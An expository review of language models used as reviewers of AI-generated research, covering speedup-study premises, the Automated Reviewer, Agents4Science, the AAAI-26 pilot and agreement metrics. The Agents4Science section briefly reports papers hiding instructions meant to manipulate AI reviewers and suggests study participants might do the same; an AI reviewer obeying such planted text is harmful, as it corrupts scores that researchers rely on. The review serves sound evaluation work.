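# Language models as reviewers of AI-generated safety research

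## Why studies of AI-assisted safety research need quality scores

AI safety research looks for ways to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, whether people misuse them or the systems act on goals their developers never intended. Researchers in the field now rely heavily on language models to write experiment code, draft proposals and sometimes take a project from question to finished paper. Language models also grade research. An *AI reviewer* is a language model, together with its prompt and the procedure for using it, that reads a piece of research and returns a score, a decision or criticisms.

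Both uses matter for measuring how much AI speeds up safety research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) advises AI companies to track this speedup separately from the speedup in capabilities research, the work that makes AI systems more powerful. If capabilities research accelerates and safety research does not, dangerous abilities could arrive before the safeguards against them. Chan and colleagues also suspect that safety work may be harder to accelerate because progress in it is harder to measure. The same difficulty makes the acceleration itself hard to measure, since someone has to judge the research, and the people qualified to do so are scarce and expensive. AI reviewers are an obvious substitute if their scores are good enough.

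### What a speedup study measures

A *speedup study* compares research done with and without AI help to measure how much faster the work goes at a given quality. The groups it compares, here the AI-assisted and unassisted researchers, are called its *arms*. The cleanest design is a randomised controlled trial, in which researchers or tasks are assigned at random to have AI help or not.

The best-known model comes from software. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, had 16 programmers list 246 real tasks from projects they already worked on, then flipped a simulated coin for nearly every task to allow or forbid AI. Their measure was the percentage change in completion time:

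S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI forbidden) − 1

An S of −50% means that tasks take half as long with AI. The trial found +19%, a slowdown, but it used the tools of early 2025. In a February follow-up, METR (2026), the nonprofit AI evaluator where Becker and colleagues work, estimated −18% for the programmers who came back, with a confidence interval from −38% to +9%. METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger, since many programmers refused to take part without AI or didn't submit the tasks for which they most wanted it.

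Earlier studies had counted lines of code or submitted changes, and AI can inflate both without anyone getting more done. In the 2025 trial, Becker and colleagues fixed the tasks before randomly assigning each one to a condition. Another developer then usually reviewed each change before it entered the project, and time spent on that reviewer's requests counted towards the total. This kept quality roughly level, so the hours were comparable. The design did not fully control for quality, however. In the follow-up, some programmers told METR that their finished work differed between the two conditions, for instance in how many tests they wrote.

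Most safety research doesn't have to pass a set quality check before it counts as finished. Suppose researchers need 30 hours on average to design and write up a test for deception in a language model without AI, and 20 hours with it. Without quality scores, a study would report that AI cut the time by 33%, a speedup of 1.5. But suppose experts rate the unassisted write-ups 7 out of 10 and the assisted ones 5. The speedup at equal quality then depends on how long the assisted researchers would need to bring their work up to a 7. If they would need four more hours, their total is 24 hours and the speedup falls to 1.25. If they would need twelve more, their total is 32 hours and AI has slowed the research down. The two groups can also be compared by when their work reached a 5. If the unassisted researchers got there after 18 hours, AI saved no time even at that lower standard.

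Asking researchers how much AI helps them does not solve the problem. METR (2026), a survey of 349 technical workers published in May, found a median reported gain of 3 times in speed but only 1.4 to 2 times in the value of the work. One reason for the gap is that people with AI take on tasks that were not worth doing before, such as building an interactive dashboard when a plain chart would have been enough. Both figures are also self-reported, and the programmers in the 2025 trial believed that AI had reduced their working time by 20% when it had increased it by 19%.

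*AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) found that experiments on writing and coding typically measure time, quality as judged by independent evaluators, or both. AI usually made people faster but did not reliably improve their work. The evidence on research itself is more limited. *Dr. Claw* (2026), which presents a workspace for AI-assisted research, reports both time and blind quality ratings for ideation, experiments and writing, but it had seven participants, who reported from memory how long the work took without AI.

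Studies can easily leave out quality scores, because AI produces text faster than people can check it. In *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI*, Sankaran and Banerjee (2026) gave three teams 100 minutes to produce an empirical paper with AI tools. Observers logged 33 exchanges with the AI and recorded no decision to accept, change or reject the output for 27 of them, though the observers may have been overloaded. An automated pipeline also wrote a complete draft on the same problem with no human involved. No independent reviewer scored that draft or the teams' papers, so the sprint does not show whether any of the research was good.

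### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

Some research tasks are harder to score for quality than others. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, places tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. A *crisp task*, such as a mathematical proof, has clear criteria by which people can verify success, and experts reliably agree on the right answer. A *fuzzy task* has no clear criterion of success, and reasonable experts may disagree about whether the output is good.

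One clearly defined task in safety research is to make a particular small model give in less often when a user states a false belief. In a 2026 study of ten such failures, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, specified for each one the behaviour to penalise, a model to fix and a scoring metric. Two teams can therefore run the same test on their fixes and compare scores.

A task is fuzzy when that test cannot check the result. Suppose a team trains a small model to deceive, shows that a detector reading the model's internal activity catches the deception, and concludes that the detector would also work on a far more capable model. The conclusion could be wrong even if the experiment is flawless, and no existing test set can check it.

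Bowkis and colleagues argue that fuzzy tasks are especially common in alignment research, the part of safety research concerned with AI systems' goals. Capabilities researchers can mostly measure what they want, so they can train a model, run a benchmark, adjust the training and repeat. Alignment researchers want to know whether a deployed model will take harmful actions of its own accord, but nobody can safely deploy a dangerous model to find out. They use proxies instead, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and then judge how far the results carry over. A benchmark can score performance on the proxy but not that judgement. Work that looks well defined also involves smaller judgements. For example, someone who automates the search for bad behaviour in a model still has to choose which behaviours to look for and how to read an ambiguous transcript.

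A fuzzy task can still be graded reliably. People recognise a bus in a photograph, for example, without being able to state a rule for doing so. Bowkis and colleagues worry about *hard-to-supervise* fuzzy tasks, on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Their historical example is the luminiferous aether, the medium through which nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travels. Experiments and new theory eventually corrected this belief, but a speedup study needs its scores within weeks.

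In a 2025 essay on automating alignment research, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith divides research by how people evaluate it. In "number go up" domains, researchers judge results mainly by a metric. In normal science, they also have to interpret experiments, but they can check their interpretations with new experiments. In conceptual research, such as threat models and overall safety strategies, people rely on thinking and argument and never get to see the answer. Carlsmith counts a lot of alignment research as normal science and is fairly optimistic about evaluating it. He is much less optimistic about evaluating conceptual research, and he notes that people already disagree about which existing alignment research is good. An AI reviewer might therefore judge some safety papers well and others badly, depending on how much of a paper's value rests on argument.

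### Reviews, scores and comparisons

Science relies on peer review to judge work that no benchmark can score. Researchers in the same field read a paper or proposal, write criticisms and recommend whether a journal, conference or funder should accept it. They often give it an *absolute score*, which rates a single work on a fixed scale, usually with a rubric that defines the numbers. Reviewers can also pick the better of two works, which is called a *pairwise comparison*, or rank a whole set. A *quality score* can be any number or ranking meant to measure how good a piece of research is.

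*Beyond Better Ideas* (Chen, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) used both absolute scores and rankings to evaluate 70 one-page research proposals from 35 student teams, some working with AI and some without. Human reviewers scored each proposal from 1 to 5 on novelty, feasibility, clarity, breadth of application, soundness and overall quality, then ranked the proposals that addressed the same question. Chen and colleagues asked four language models to do the same with the same rubric. Researchers call a model used this way a "language model as judge", and it is the simplest form of AI reviewer.

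Absolute scores are less reliable when reviewers use the scale differently, since a strict reviewer's 3 may be a generous one's 4. Pairwise comparisons avoid this problem because a reviewer's strictness applies to both works, but they show only which work is better, not by how much. The number of pairs also grows quickly, reaching 780 for 40 write-ups. The works must also be similar enough to compare fairly. In the study by Chen and colleagues, the two arms shared only one of 20 research questions, so the rankings could not show which arm did better.

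A benchmark can combine scores with pairwise comparisons. For *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), safety researchers scored research proposals from 1 to 5, and the benchmark keeps only pairs whose scores differ by at least two points. A model under test can then compare the two proposals directly or score each one separately, in which case the higher score counts as its preference.

A speedup study needs to score both arms by the same standard, whoever does the scoring. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends using one rubric for all the work, registering it before data collection, and not telling graders which arm each piece of work came from. It also warns that AI can raise scores by making work more fluent or simply longer.

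### The argument for AI reviewers

Speedup studies are expensive even before grading. *We need to get serious about uplift studies*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that 50 one-hour tasks cost roughly $10,000, and perhaps ten times as much when the participants are experts in a field like AI research. Expert grading adds to that cost. If three experts each spend two hours on each of 60 write-ups, grading takes 360 hours, or $54,000 at the $150 an hour that METR paid its programmers in 2025. The case for using AI reviewers instead rests on four premises.

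1. AI reviewers' scores track expert judgement of safety research.
2. AI reviewers do not favour either arm.
3. Their remaining errors average out.
4. They cost less than experts for the same precision.

If all four hold, a speedup study can replace most of its expert grading with AI reviewers and still get the right answer.

**Premise 1** would be false if AI reviewers' rankings of safety research matched an expert's much less closely than a second expert's rankings do. The test uses a second expert as the benchmark because experts disagree with each other. It compares rankings because a reviewer can score close to the experts' average without distinguishing better papers from worse ones. A reviewer that gave every paper a 3.5, for example, might rarely be far off. Qwen 2.5 72B, an older model that Chen and colleagues tested, came close to this. Its scores were about as close to the human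 panel's average as an individual human's were, but its rankings had almost no relation to the panel's. Good results on machine-learning papers in general would not establish the premise either, because much of safety research is fuzzy. On the TASTE proposals, the best model agreed with the experts' preferences 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for human researchers. Even if the premise is true, an AI reviewer that agrees with experts will also reproduce the flaws in their judgement.

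**Premise 2** concerns *differential bias*, the extra points a reviewer gives one arm over the other for work of equal quality. General leniency does no harm, because adding half a point to everything doesn't change the difference between the arms. An AI reviewer would refute the premise if, relative to blinded experts, it gave assisted work a bigger bonus than unassisted work. Chen and colleagues saw a pattern of this kind in GPT-4.1, also an older model. It scored the AI-assisted proposals 0.29 points above the human panel and the others 0.16 above, while the panel gave both arms the same average. With 70 proposals, the gap of 0.13 could still be due to chance (p = 0.059). Hiding the arm from the reviewer would not remove such a bias if the model responds to the prose itself. Premise 1 doesn't rule out this bias either, since a reviewer can order the work correctly within each arm and still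 add a bonus to one of them.

**Premise 3** holds only if errors are independent of each other. If an AI reviewer scores one paper too high and the next too low for unrelated reasons, the errors partly cancel in the average. They do not cancel if the reviewer misses the same kind of flaw every time, or if a second model misses it too. Models that share training data may well miss the same flaws, and Bowkis and colleagues expect the mistakes in AI-written research to be concentrated among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. One could refute the premise by planting known flaws in papers and showing that repeated reviews, by one model or several, consistently miss the same ones.

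**Premise 4** depends on the total cost of a study, not just the price of each reading. It looks safest because having a model read a paper costs far less than paying an expert to, but noisy scores force a study to collect more write-ups to detect the same difference between the arms. Doubling the variance of the scores doubles the number of write-ups needed, and each one takes a researcher 20 or 30 hours in the example above. Experts may also have to score part of the output, an *expert sample*, to check or correct the AI scores. The premise fails if the extra write-ups and the expert sample together cost more than paying experts to read everything.

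## How AI reviewers are built and where they have been used

Developers usually build an AI reviewer by splitting the review into steps, making the model check its own draft, or combining several reviews, rather than relying on a single prompt. Some conferences have begun to use AI reviewers on real submissions. Submission numbers are growing fast. According to Raffel's *Three Machine Learning Publication Venues for the Research Agent Era*, NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, received around 40,000 submissions in 2026, twice as many as the year before.

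### The Automated Reviewer

The AI Scientist is a system that proposes machine-learning experiments, runs them and writes up the results as a paper. Its developers, at the company Sakana AI and several universities, wanted to grade these papers in bulk, so they built the Automated Reviewer, which follows the procedure of a large conference. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Scientist*, describe the first version, which used OpenAI's GPT-4o:

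1. A program extracts the text of the paper and puts it into a prompt, together with the NeurIPS reviewer guidelines and one example of a finished review. The model fills in the conference's form. It lists strengths and weaknesses, scores the paper's soundness, presentation and contribution, gives an overall score and a confidence level, and decides whether to accept.
2. The model rereads its review and revises it, five times over. Researchers call this self-reflection.
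3. The program collects five such reviews of the same paper. They differ because a language model picks its words partly at random.
4. A last prompt gives the model the role of area chair, the senior researcher who turns reviews into a decision, and asks it to merge the five reviews into one.

Lu and colleagues tested this procedure on 500 papers submitted in 2022 to ICLR, another large conference, which publishes its decisions. Self-reflection and the example review each added about two percentage points of accuracy. Combining five reviews made the results less variable but hardly more accurate.

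The cut-off for acceptance mattered more. With an example review in the prompt, GPT-4o rejected 76% of the papers that the conference had accepted. Lu and colleagues therefore ignored its decisions and counted any paper it gave an overall score of 6 or more as accepted. This lowered the figure to 39%, but raised the share of the conference's rejected papers that were counted as accepted from 4% to 31%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead accepted 95% of the papers that the conference had rejected, and needed a cut-off of 8.

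The current version is simpler. Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, replaced GPT-4o with o4-mini, an OpenAI model trained to reason before it answers, and dropped both the self-reflection and the example review. They kept the form, the five reviews and the merging step. They chose this design after an ablation study, which adds or removes one component at a time to see what it contributes. Some of the results were:

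| Version of the reviewer | Share of rejected papers it accepted | Share of accepted papers it rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One review, standard prompt | 45% | 15% |
| Prompt adds: accept when unsure | 88% | 0% |
| Prompt adds: reject when unsure | 18% | 41% |
| One round of self-reflection | 47% | 16% |
| One example review | 47% | 15% |
| Three reviews combined | 43% | 15% |
| Five reviews combined | 42% | 9% |

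Only the five-review version improved on every measure that Yamada and colleagues used, and even this gain is uncertain. One measure was balanced accuracy, the share of correct decisions on a sample with equal numbers of accepted and rejected papers. It rose from 0.72 with one review to 0.77 with five, but the margin of error was about ±0.11, and with three reviews it fell to 0.66. There is no obvious reason why three reviews should be worse than one, so some of this is probably noise. On a larger set of 1,000 papers, the five-review version scored 0.69, close to the 0.66 agreement between two human committees. The choice of model made a bigger difference than any extra step, since GPT-4o scored only 0.54 in the same comparison.

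The table also shows how easily wording changes a reviewer's strictness. Depending on one added instruction, o4-mini accepted either 18% or 88% of the papers that humans had rejected. In a speedup study, this would do little harm as long as both arms got the same prompt and the scores did not bunch at one end of the scale. It would matter a lot to anyone who wanted to report that AI-assisted papers are "good enough to publish". Yamada and colleagues had this problem when they submitted three AI-generated papers to an ICLR workshop, where standards are lower than at the main conference. The Automated Reviewer scored all three below the acceptance threshold. After they adjusted its prompt for a workshop, it passed the one paper that the human reviewers liked.

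Both versions receive only the finished manuscript. Without the code, the experiment logs or a way to search the literature, the reviewer has to take the reported results on trust and judge novelty from memory. A sample review from 2024 shows the consequences. The reviewer rejected a paper about a method for generating simple two-dimensional shapes, giving it a 5 and asking for more theory and more varied data. Lu and colleagues, who had the code, found that a layer meant to enlarge the model's input did not really do so. They also noticed that the paper reported a worse result as a "3.3% improvement". By their account, the reviewer touched on the first problem only by asking for more detail about the layer. The review did not list the second problem as a weakness, though it was visible in the text.

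### Using the scores to compare models

In The AI Scientist, a review can guide revisions to a paper or help the system choose its next idea. The developers also use the scores to find out which language model does the best research, which is much closer to the purpose of a speedup study.

In 2024, Lu and colleagues gave four models the same starting code and had each propose about 50 ideas and try to turn them into papers, which GPT-4o then graded. In one of three research areas, the average scores were 3.82 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 3.70 for GPT-4o, 3.32 for DeepSeek Coder and 2.30 for Llama 3.1 405B. Lu and colleagues' own reading also put Claude first and GPT-4o second. However, GPT-4o was grading its own papers as well as the other models'. The averages also cover only finished papers, and GPT-4o finished 16 while Claude finished 38, mainly because only 17 of GPT-4o's ideas got through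 the experiment stage. If GPT-4o's weaker projects failed, its average is too high. A speedup study would have the same problem if more people in one arm gave up before submitting anything.

Yamada and colleagues extended the comparison to eleven author models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude Sonnet 4. They found that scores rose steadily with the author model's release date and concluded that better models will write better papers. They also gave Claude Sonnet 4 different budgets for running experiments, and larger budgets led to higher scores.

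Both results are based on few papers, with three or six for each author model and six for each budget. The Automated Reviewer graded each of the six papers at a given budget five times, and Yamada and colleagues calculated the error bars as if these grades were 30 separate observations. The error bars are too narrow, because grading the same paper five times reduces the randomness in its score but doesn't add information about how good the next paper will be.

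The trend over time also depends on premise 2. If o4-mini prefers the prose of newer models, some of the apparent improvement is differential bias. There is too little human evidence to settle this. Yamada and colleagues sent three papers to the workshop, which accepted about 70% of its submissions, and one scored well enough to get in. All three came from the same system, and the team had picked them from a larger batch, so they cannot show whether newer models write better papers.

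### Agents4Science

In October 2025, researchers at Stanford and the company Together AI held Agents4Science, an online conference at which AI systems were both the main authors and the first reviewers. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) describes how it went.

The conference received 315 submissions and rejected 62 as incomplete. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each reviewed the other 253, scoring them from 1 to 6 under the NeurIPS guidelines. All three models had the same prompt, which the organisers had tuned on ICLR papers to make the models' scores correlate as well as possible with the human averages. The 79 papers with an average of at least 4 went to a human expert, who did not see the AI reviews. The organisers then considered the AI and human reviews and accepted 48 papers.

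Even with the same prompt, GPT-5 gave the papers an average score of 2.30, Claude 3.0 and Gemini 4.23. The models' scores had an average pairwise correlation of 0.48, which indicates moderate agreement about which papers were better. On the 79 papers that experts also read, GPT-5's scores differed from the experts' by 0.91 points on average, Claude's by 1.09 and Gemini's by 2.73, which is more than half the length of the scale.

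Those distances reflect strictness more than judgement. Premise 1 depends on how well the AI and human rankings matched, which Bianchi and colleagues do not report. The experts also saw only papers that the models rated highly, so nobody knows how many good ones the models rejected. The 48 acceptances are not an independent check either, because they were based partly on the AI reviews.

The written reviews give a better idea of what the models could do. All three models noticed contradictions in one paper's presentation of its main results, including conflicting claims about which gene was the best marker of a disease's course. In another paper, a model spotted that a statistic was 0.0148 in the text and 0.005 in a table. A model and a human expert independently criticised a third paper for testing only a simplified case. But Gemini called one paper "technically flawless", although the human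 reviewer suspected that its authors had shown only the favourable results.

The organisers had to run further checks. An automated search flagged at least one possibly invented reference in more than half of the 253 papers. A scan for hidden instructions found two papers containing text meant to manipulate the AI reviewers, and the conference accepted neither. Participants in a speedup study might also hide instructions in their work if they knew a model would grade it and had something to gain from a high score.

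Other venues also combine several AI reviewers with a human decision. The Generative Economic Review, a journal launched in May 2026, uses three AI reviewers and leaves the decision to a single human editor, according to its mission statement, *Generative Knowledge* (2026). The statement's listed author is an AI research agent.

### The AAAI-26 pilot

The largest trial so far took place at AAAI-26, a major AI conference held in 2026. All 22,977 papers that reached full review got one clearly labelled AI review alongside at least two human ones. The AI review gave no score or recommendation and did not replace a human reviewer. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues report in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) that the whole run took less than a day and cost under $1 per paper, which OpenAI covered with free credits.

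Their system used GPT-5 and gave it far more to work with than the Automated Reviewer gets. It supplied each paper both as a PDF and as a text version with the equations and tables written out, because the model had misread these in early tests. GPT-5 then went through the paper in five stages:

- *Story*: does the paper address a real gap, and does the evidence support its main claim?
- *Presentation*: can a researcher follow it?
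- *Evaluations*: are the datasets, comparisons and statistics adequate?
- *Correctness*: do the equations, proofs and algorithms hold up?
- *Significance*: what does the paper add to published work?

The model could run code during the evaluation and correctness stages and search the web during the significance stage. It then combined its findings into a draft review, checked the draft against the paper for unsupported claims, and revised it. Another model then screened the reviews for problems such as offensive language or revealed identities, and people inspected the ones it flagged.

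To see what the extra stages add, Biswas and colleagues had a model plant 783 errors in copies of published papers, one error per copy. A single prompt to review the paper caught 43% of them, and the full system caught 64%. For errors about a paper's significance, the dedicated stage caught 53%, but the final review included only 45% because the model dropped some while writing it. The search instructions also told the model to disregard preprints and other work that had not passed peer review, which could cause trouble in safety research because much of its literature has not been peer reviewed.

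After the reviews came out, the organisers surveyed authors, reviewers and the senior committee members who oversee them. The 5,834 responses rated individual reviews, human or AI, on a scale from −2 to +2. AI reviews did better on six of nine criteria. Their biggest leads were in:

- identifying technical errors (0.67 points)
- raising points the respondent had not considered (0.61)
- suggesting improvements to the presentation (0.54) and the research design (0.49)
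- thoroughness (0.48)

Respondents also thought AI reviews were more likely than human ones to dwell on minor issues (by 0.38 points), to contain technical errors (0.22) and to make wrong or unhelpful suggestions (0.11). Overall, 54% found the AI reviews useful and 20% did not.

These figures are probably somewhat too favourable to the AI. People chose whether to respond, and they knew which reviews came from a model. Authors also supplied about 65% of the responses on human reviews but only 29% of those on AI reviews, and they favoured the AI more strongly than reviewers and committee members did. Authors may have been harsher on the human reviewers, whose scores could get their papers rejected, but that can't fully explain their preference, because authors whose papers were accepted also rated the AI reviews as more thorough.

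Reviewers and committee members were more reserved. 47% of them agreed that the AI review had found concerns a human would have struggled to catch, but 49% agreed that it had missed points a human would probably have caught. Only 14% said it had changed their view of the paper. Authors were split on whether the AI had raised important points missing from the human reviews, with 34% agreeing and 38% disagreeing.

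In the written comments, the most common complaint was that AI reviews judged novelty, significance and impact poorly. People also complained about nitpicking, excessive length, misreadings and a shallow grasp of the field. The first complaint matters most for a speedup study, because a quality score has to reflect how much a paper is worth compared with others, and a reviewer can find many real flaws in a paper and still have little idea of that. The AAAI-26 pilot is evidence that AI criticisms can be useful, but its AI reviewer never gave a score, so the pilot provides no evidence that AI scores can be trusted.

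### Journals for safety research

Safety researchers are trying out both AI authorship and AI review. The Machine Institute publishes *Mirror*, a fully automated journal of AI interpretability, the field that studies what happens inside AI models. According to the journal's description of itself, reproduced in a Living Library notice, language models carry out all of the research and write it up, and the research is also about language models. Much of it is mechanistic interpretability, which explains a model's behaviour by breaking it down into operations on the model's internal representations.

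Like Chan and colleagues, the Machine Institute worries that safety work could fall behind capabilities research, so it wants the same automated tools applied to interpretability. The journal welcomes incremental and confirmatory results, on the grounds that AI systems can read far more papers than people can. It also expects its papers to become training data for future automated safety researchers.

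This plan makes quality control more important, because a wrong result could end up in the training data of the systems that do the next round of research. The description covers who writes the papers but includes no procedure for reviewing them. Rerunning an experiment can test many interpretability claims, so an AI reviewer with access to the code could in principle check more than the Automated Reviewer can.

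The Alignment journal, a new venue for alignment research, has more cautious plans. Its organisers expect authors and reviewers to use AI heavily and do not want to forbid it. They are building a tool that checks each submission, before it goes to reviewers, for mistakes that an editor can confirm by reading a paragraph or two, such as a mathematical slip, an unreliable inference or a failure to address a standard counterargument. At first only the editor will see the results. If the tool proves accurate, the journal may return flagged papers to their authors without review. Authors could resubmit after considering the criticism and fixing any valid problems.

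The organisers limit the tool to checkable problems because they think language models are still weak on questions that require understanding a long document as a whole. They also doubt that AI can do much to settle disputes about a paper's importance, which often depend on experience and taste that people find hard to put into words. Editors will also get automatic estimates of whether a text is AI-written, but only as a reason to look more closely. In the organisers' experience, text that is easy to recognise as mostly AI-generated tends to be low quality for now, though they expect that to change as models write better.

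The journal may also buy full AI reports from a commercial service, at around $30 each, if reviewers find them more useful than what an ordinary chatbot gives them. Reviewers would see the AI report only after submitting their own, so that it could not sway their first judgement. A speedup study in which experts score some of the work to check the AI reviewer would benefit from the same precaution, because experts who had already seen the AI's scores could not check them independently.

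## Agreement with human scores and decisions

Most of the evidence for premise 1 comes from studies of *verdict-level agreement*, which compare an AI reviewer's scores or accept/reject decisions with those of human reviewers. Several of these studies conclude that AI reviewers agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. Whether that is right depends on how the researchers measure agreement and how much the human reviewers relied on AI themselves.

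### Four ways to measure agreement

Yamada and colleagues compared decisions using *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of accepted papers that the reviewer also accepts and the share of rejected papers that it also rejects. Plain accuracy can mislead. If a conference rejects 65% of its submissions, a reviewer that rejects everything is right 65% of the time, but its balanced accuracy is only 0.5, the same as for coin flips. Balanced accuracy doesn't show which kind of mistake a reviewer makes, so one that rejects half of the good papers can get the same figure as one that accepts half of the bad ones.

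*F1* also measures agreement on decisions. It combines recall, the share of accepted papers that the reviewer accepts, with precision, the share of the reviewer's acceptances that the conference accepted too:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 doesn't count correct rejections, so it favors lenient reviewers. It also rises when the sample contains a larger share of accepted papers. A reviewer that accepts everything scores 0.52 if the conference accepted 35% of the papers, and 0.61 if it accepted 44%. Lu and colleagues called the 2024 Automated Reviewer's F1 of 0.57 superhuman because human committees scored 0.49. In the same test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted almost every paper and scored 0.55, also above the human committees.

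*Rank correlation* measures whether the reviewer puts papers in the same order as humans do. It is 1 if the orders match exactly, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. It is unaffected by differences in strictness, which suits a speedup study, but also by the size of the gaps between papers. A reviewer that scores every paper between 5.0 and 5.4 can still have a perfect rank correlation.

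*Mean score distance* is the average gap between the reviewer's score and the human average. Some studies divide the gap by the length of the scale and subtract the result from one, so that higher is better. Suppose that five papers have human averages of 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 on a scale from 1 to 10, where the largest possible gap is 9 points. Two imaginary reviewers score them like this:

| | Scores for the five papers | One minus normalised distance | Rank correlation |
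|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers 5 | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0.867 | None: it ranks no paper above another |
| Always three points too generous | 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 | 0.667 | 1 |

The reviewer that always answers 5 is off by 2, 1, 0, 1 and 2 points, or 1.2 on average, so its distance score is 1 − 1.2 ÷ 9 = 0.867. That is higher than the generous reviewer's score, even though a reviewer that always answers 5 can't distinguish between papers. The generous reviewer would be far more useful in a speedup study, where uniform leniency does no harm.

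*Style over Substance* (Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) used this measure on 504 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, as a side check in an experiment on writing style. For each paper, it compared one human reviewer's score, and the AI's, with the average of the other human reviewers' scores. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.882, the humans 0.835, GPT-5.5 0.811 and Gemini 3.5 Flash 0.791. Claude seems to beat the humans, but a result of 0.867 would have beaten them too. The measure penalises individual humans for giving high or low scores that their colleagues don't share, which they often do. A reviewer that stays near the middle of the scale avoids this penalty whether or not it can recognise a good paper.

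Claude scored a random accepted paper higher than a random rejected one about 71% of the time, counting ties as half. Macharla Vasu and colleagues also converted each model's scores into predicted probabilities of acceptance and calculated the average squared error. Always predicting 50% would give an error of 0.250. Claude's error was 0.215, Gemini's 0.238 and GPT-5.5's 0.243. GPT-5.5 came closer than Gemini to the human scores, but it was slightly worse at predicting the decisions and hardly better than always predicting 50%.

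Premise 1 is about ranking, so rank correlation is the most relevant of the four. It isn't quite enough, because a speedup study also compares the average quality of the two arms. If a reviewer ranks papers well but halves the differences between their scores, a real gap of two points between the arms will look like a gap of one.

### How well humans agree with each other

Inconsistency in human decisions limits how closely any reviewer can match them. To measure this inconsistency, the NeurIPS programme chairs in 2014, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, sent 166 submissions to two separate committees. The committees disagreed about 43 of them, and each rejected roughly half of the papers that the other accepted.

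NeurIPS repeated the experiment on a larger scale in 2021, with similar results. Lu and colleagues calculated that the two committees agreed on 73% of papers. Two committees that each accepted a random quarter of the papers would agree on 62.5%. Each committee rejected 52% of the papers the other accepted and accepted 17% of those the other rejected, which gives a balanced accuracy of 0.66 for one committee measured against the other.

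Even a perfect reviewer would not reach a balanced accuracy of 1.0 against these decisions. Suppose that true quality and the committees' errors both follow bell curves, and that the two committees err independently. A reviewer that knew every paper's true quality and accepted the same share of papers would score about 0.74. An AI reviewer that scores 0.66 is much closer to that limit than to 1.0. But if both committees make the same mistakes, such as overrating fashionable topics, an AI reviewer can score well by making those mistakes too.

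Noise also makes some comparisons unfair, because an average of several human scores is less noisy than a single score. On 500 papers from ICLR 2022, Lu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.18 between the Automated Reviewer's score and the average human score, compared with 0.14 between two individual human reviewers. They concluded that the AI agreed with the average human more closely than individual humans agreed with each other.

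The trouble is that the AI had an easier target. Averaging several reviewers cancels part of their individual quirks, so any score that contains some information about quality will correlate better with the average than with one person. Let *r* be the correlation between two individual humans and *k* the number of humans in the average. If all reviewers are equally noisy and their errors are independent, one more human should correlate with that average at:

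r × √k ÷ √(1 + (k − 1) × r)

If the correlation between two human reviewers is 0.14, the expected correlation between one human and the average of four others is 0.28 ÷ √1.42, or about 0.23. The AI's correlation with the average of four people is lower, at 0.18. This corresponds to about 0.11 with one person, compared with 0.14 for a second human.

Lu and colleagues do not say how many reviewers each paper had, so four is an assumption. The AI also doesn't beat an extra human if there were three reviewers (expected human correlation 0.21) or two (0.185). A correlation based on 500 papers has a margin of error of about ±0.09, so the data are compatible with an AI reviewer that is as good as one human or somewhat worse, but they don't support the claim that it is better.

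They are also weak evidence of how well the AI or the extra human judges quality. If r is 0.14, even a perfect judge of quality would have a correlation of only 0.37 with a single reviewer and 0.63 with the average of four. The correlations for the AI and the extra human are both far lower.

### Decisions on machine-learning papers

The 2026 version of the Automated Reviewer does better. Conference decisions are public, so a model may have learned the fate of older papers during training. Yamada and colleagues therefore tested their reviewer separately on papers from before and after its knowledge cutoff, the date at which the model's training data end:

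| | Automated Reviewer on 2017–2024 papers | Automated Reviewer on 2025 papers | One NeurIPS 2021 committee against the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Accuracy | 65% | 63% | 73% |
| F1 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| Share of rejected papers accepted | 45% | 52% | 17% |
| Share of accepted papers rejected | 17% | 17% | 52% |

Balanced accuracy fell by 0.03 after the cutoff, which is within the margin of error, so memory probably explains little of the result. F1 rose, but only because a larger share of the papers in the 2025 sample had been accepted (44% instead of 35%). At the earlier acceptance rate, F1 would have fallen to about 0.59.

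The AI predicts a committee's decisions about as well as a second committee does, as measured by balanced accuracy. This comparison is fairer than the one from 2024 because each figure measures agreement with a single committee's decisions. However, the AI judged ICLR papers and the humans judged NeurIPS papers. Their mistakes also went in opposite directions, with each committee rejecting half of the papers the other accepted and the AI accepting half of the rejected papers. On the older papers, the AI's plain accuracy was no higher than a reviewer would get by rejecting everything.

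Results looked much worse in an independent test of the 2024 version. In *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) gave it ten human-written papers, five of which human reviewers had accepted. It rejected nine. Beel and colleagues write that those nine included four of the accepted papers, but they also write that human reviewers had rejected the one paper it passed, which would mean it rejected all five accepted papers.

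Ten papers are too few to establish much, and Beel and colleagues used GPT-4o's own strict decisions, without the cut-off that Lu and colleagues had added. The reviewer also rejected all seven papers that Beel and colleagues had generated with The AI Scientist. Those papers were poor, but the rejections don't show that the reviewer can recognize poor work, because it rejects nearly everything.

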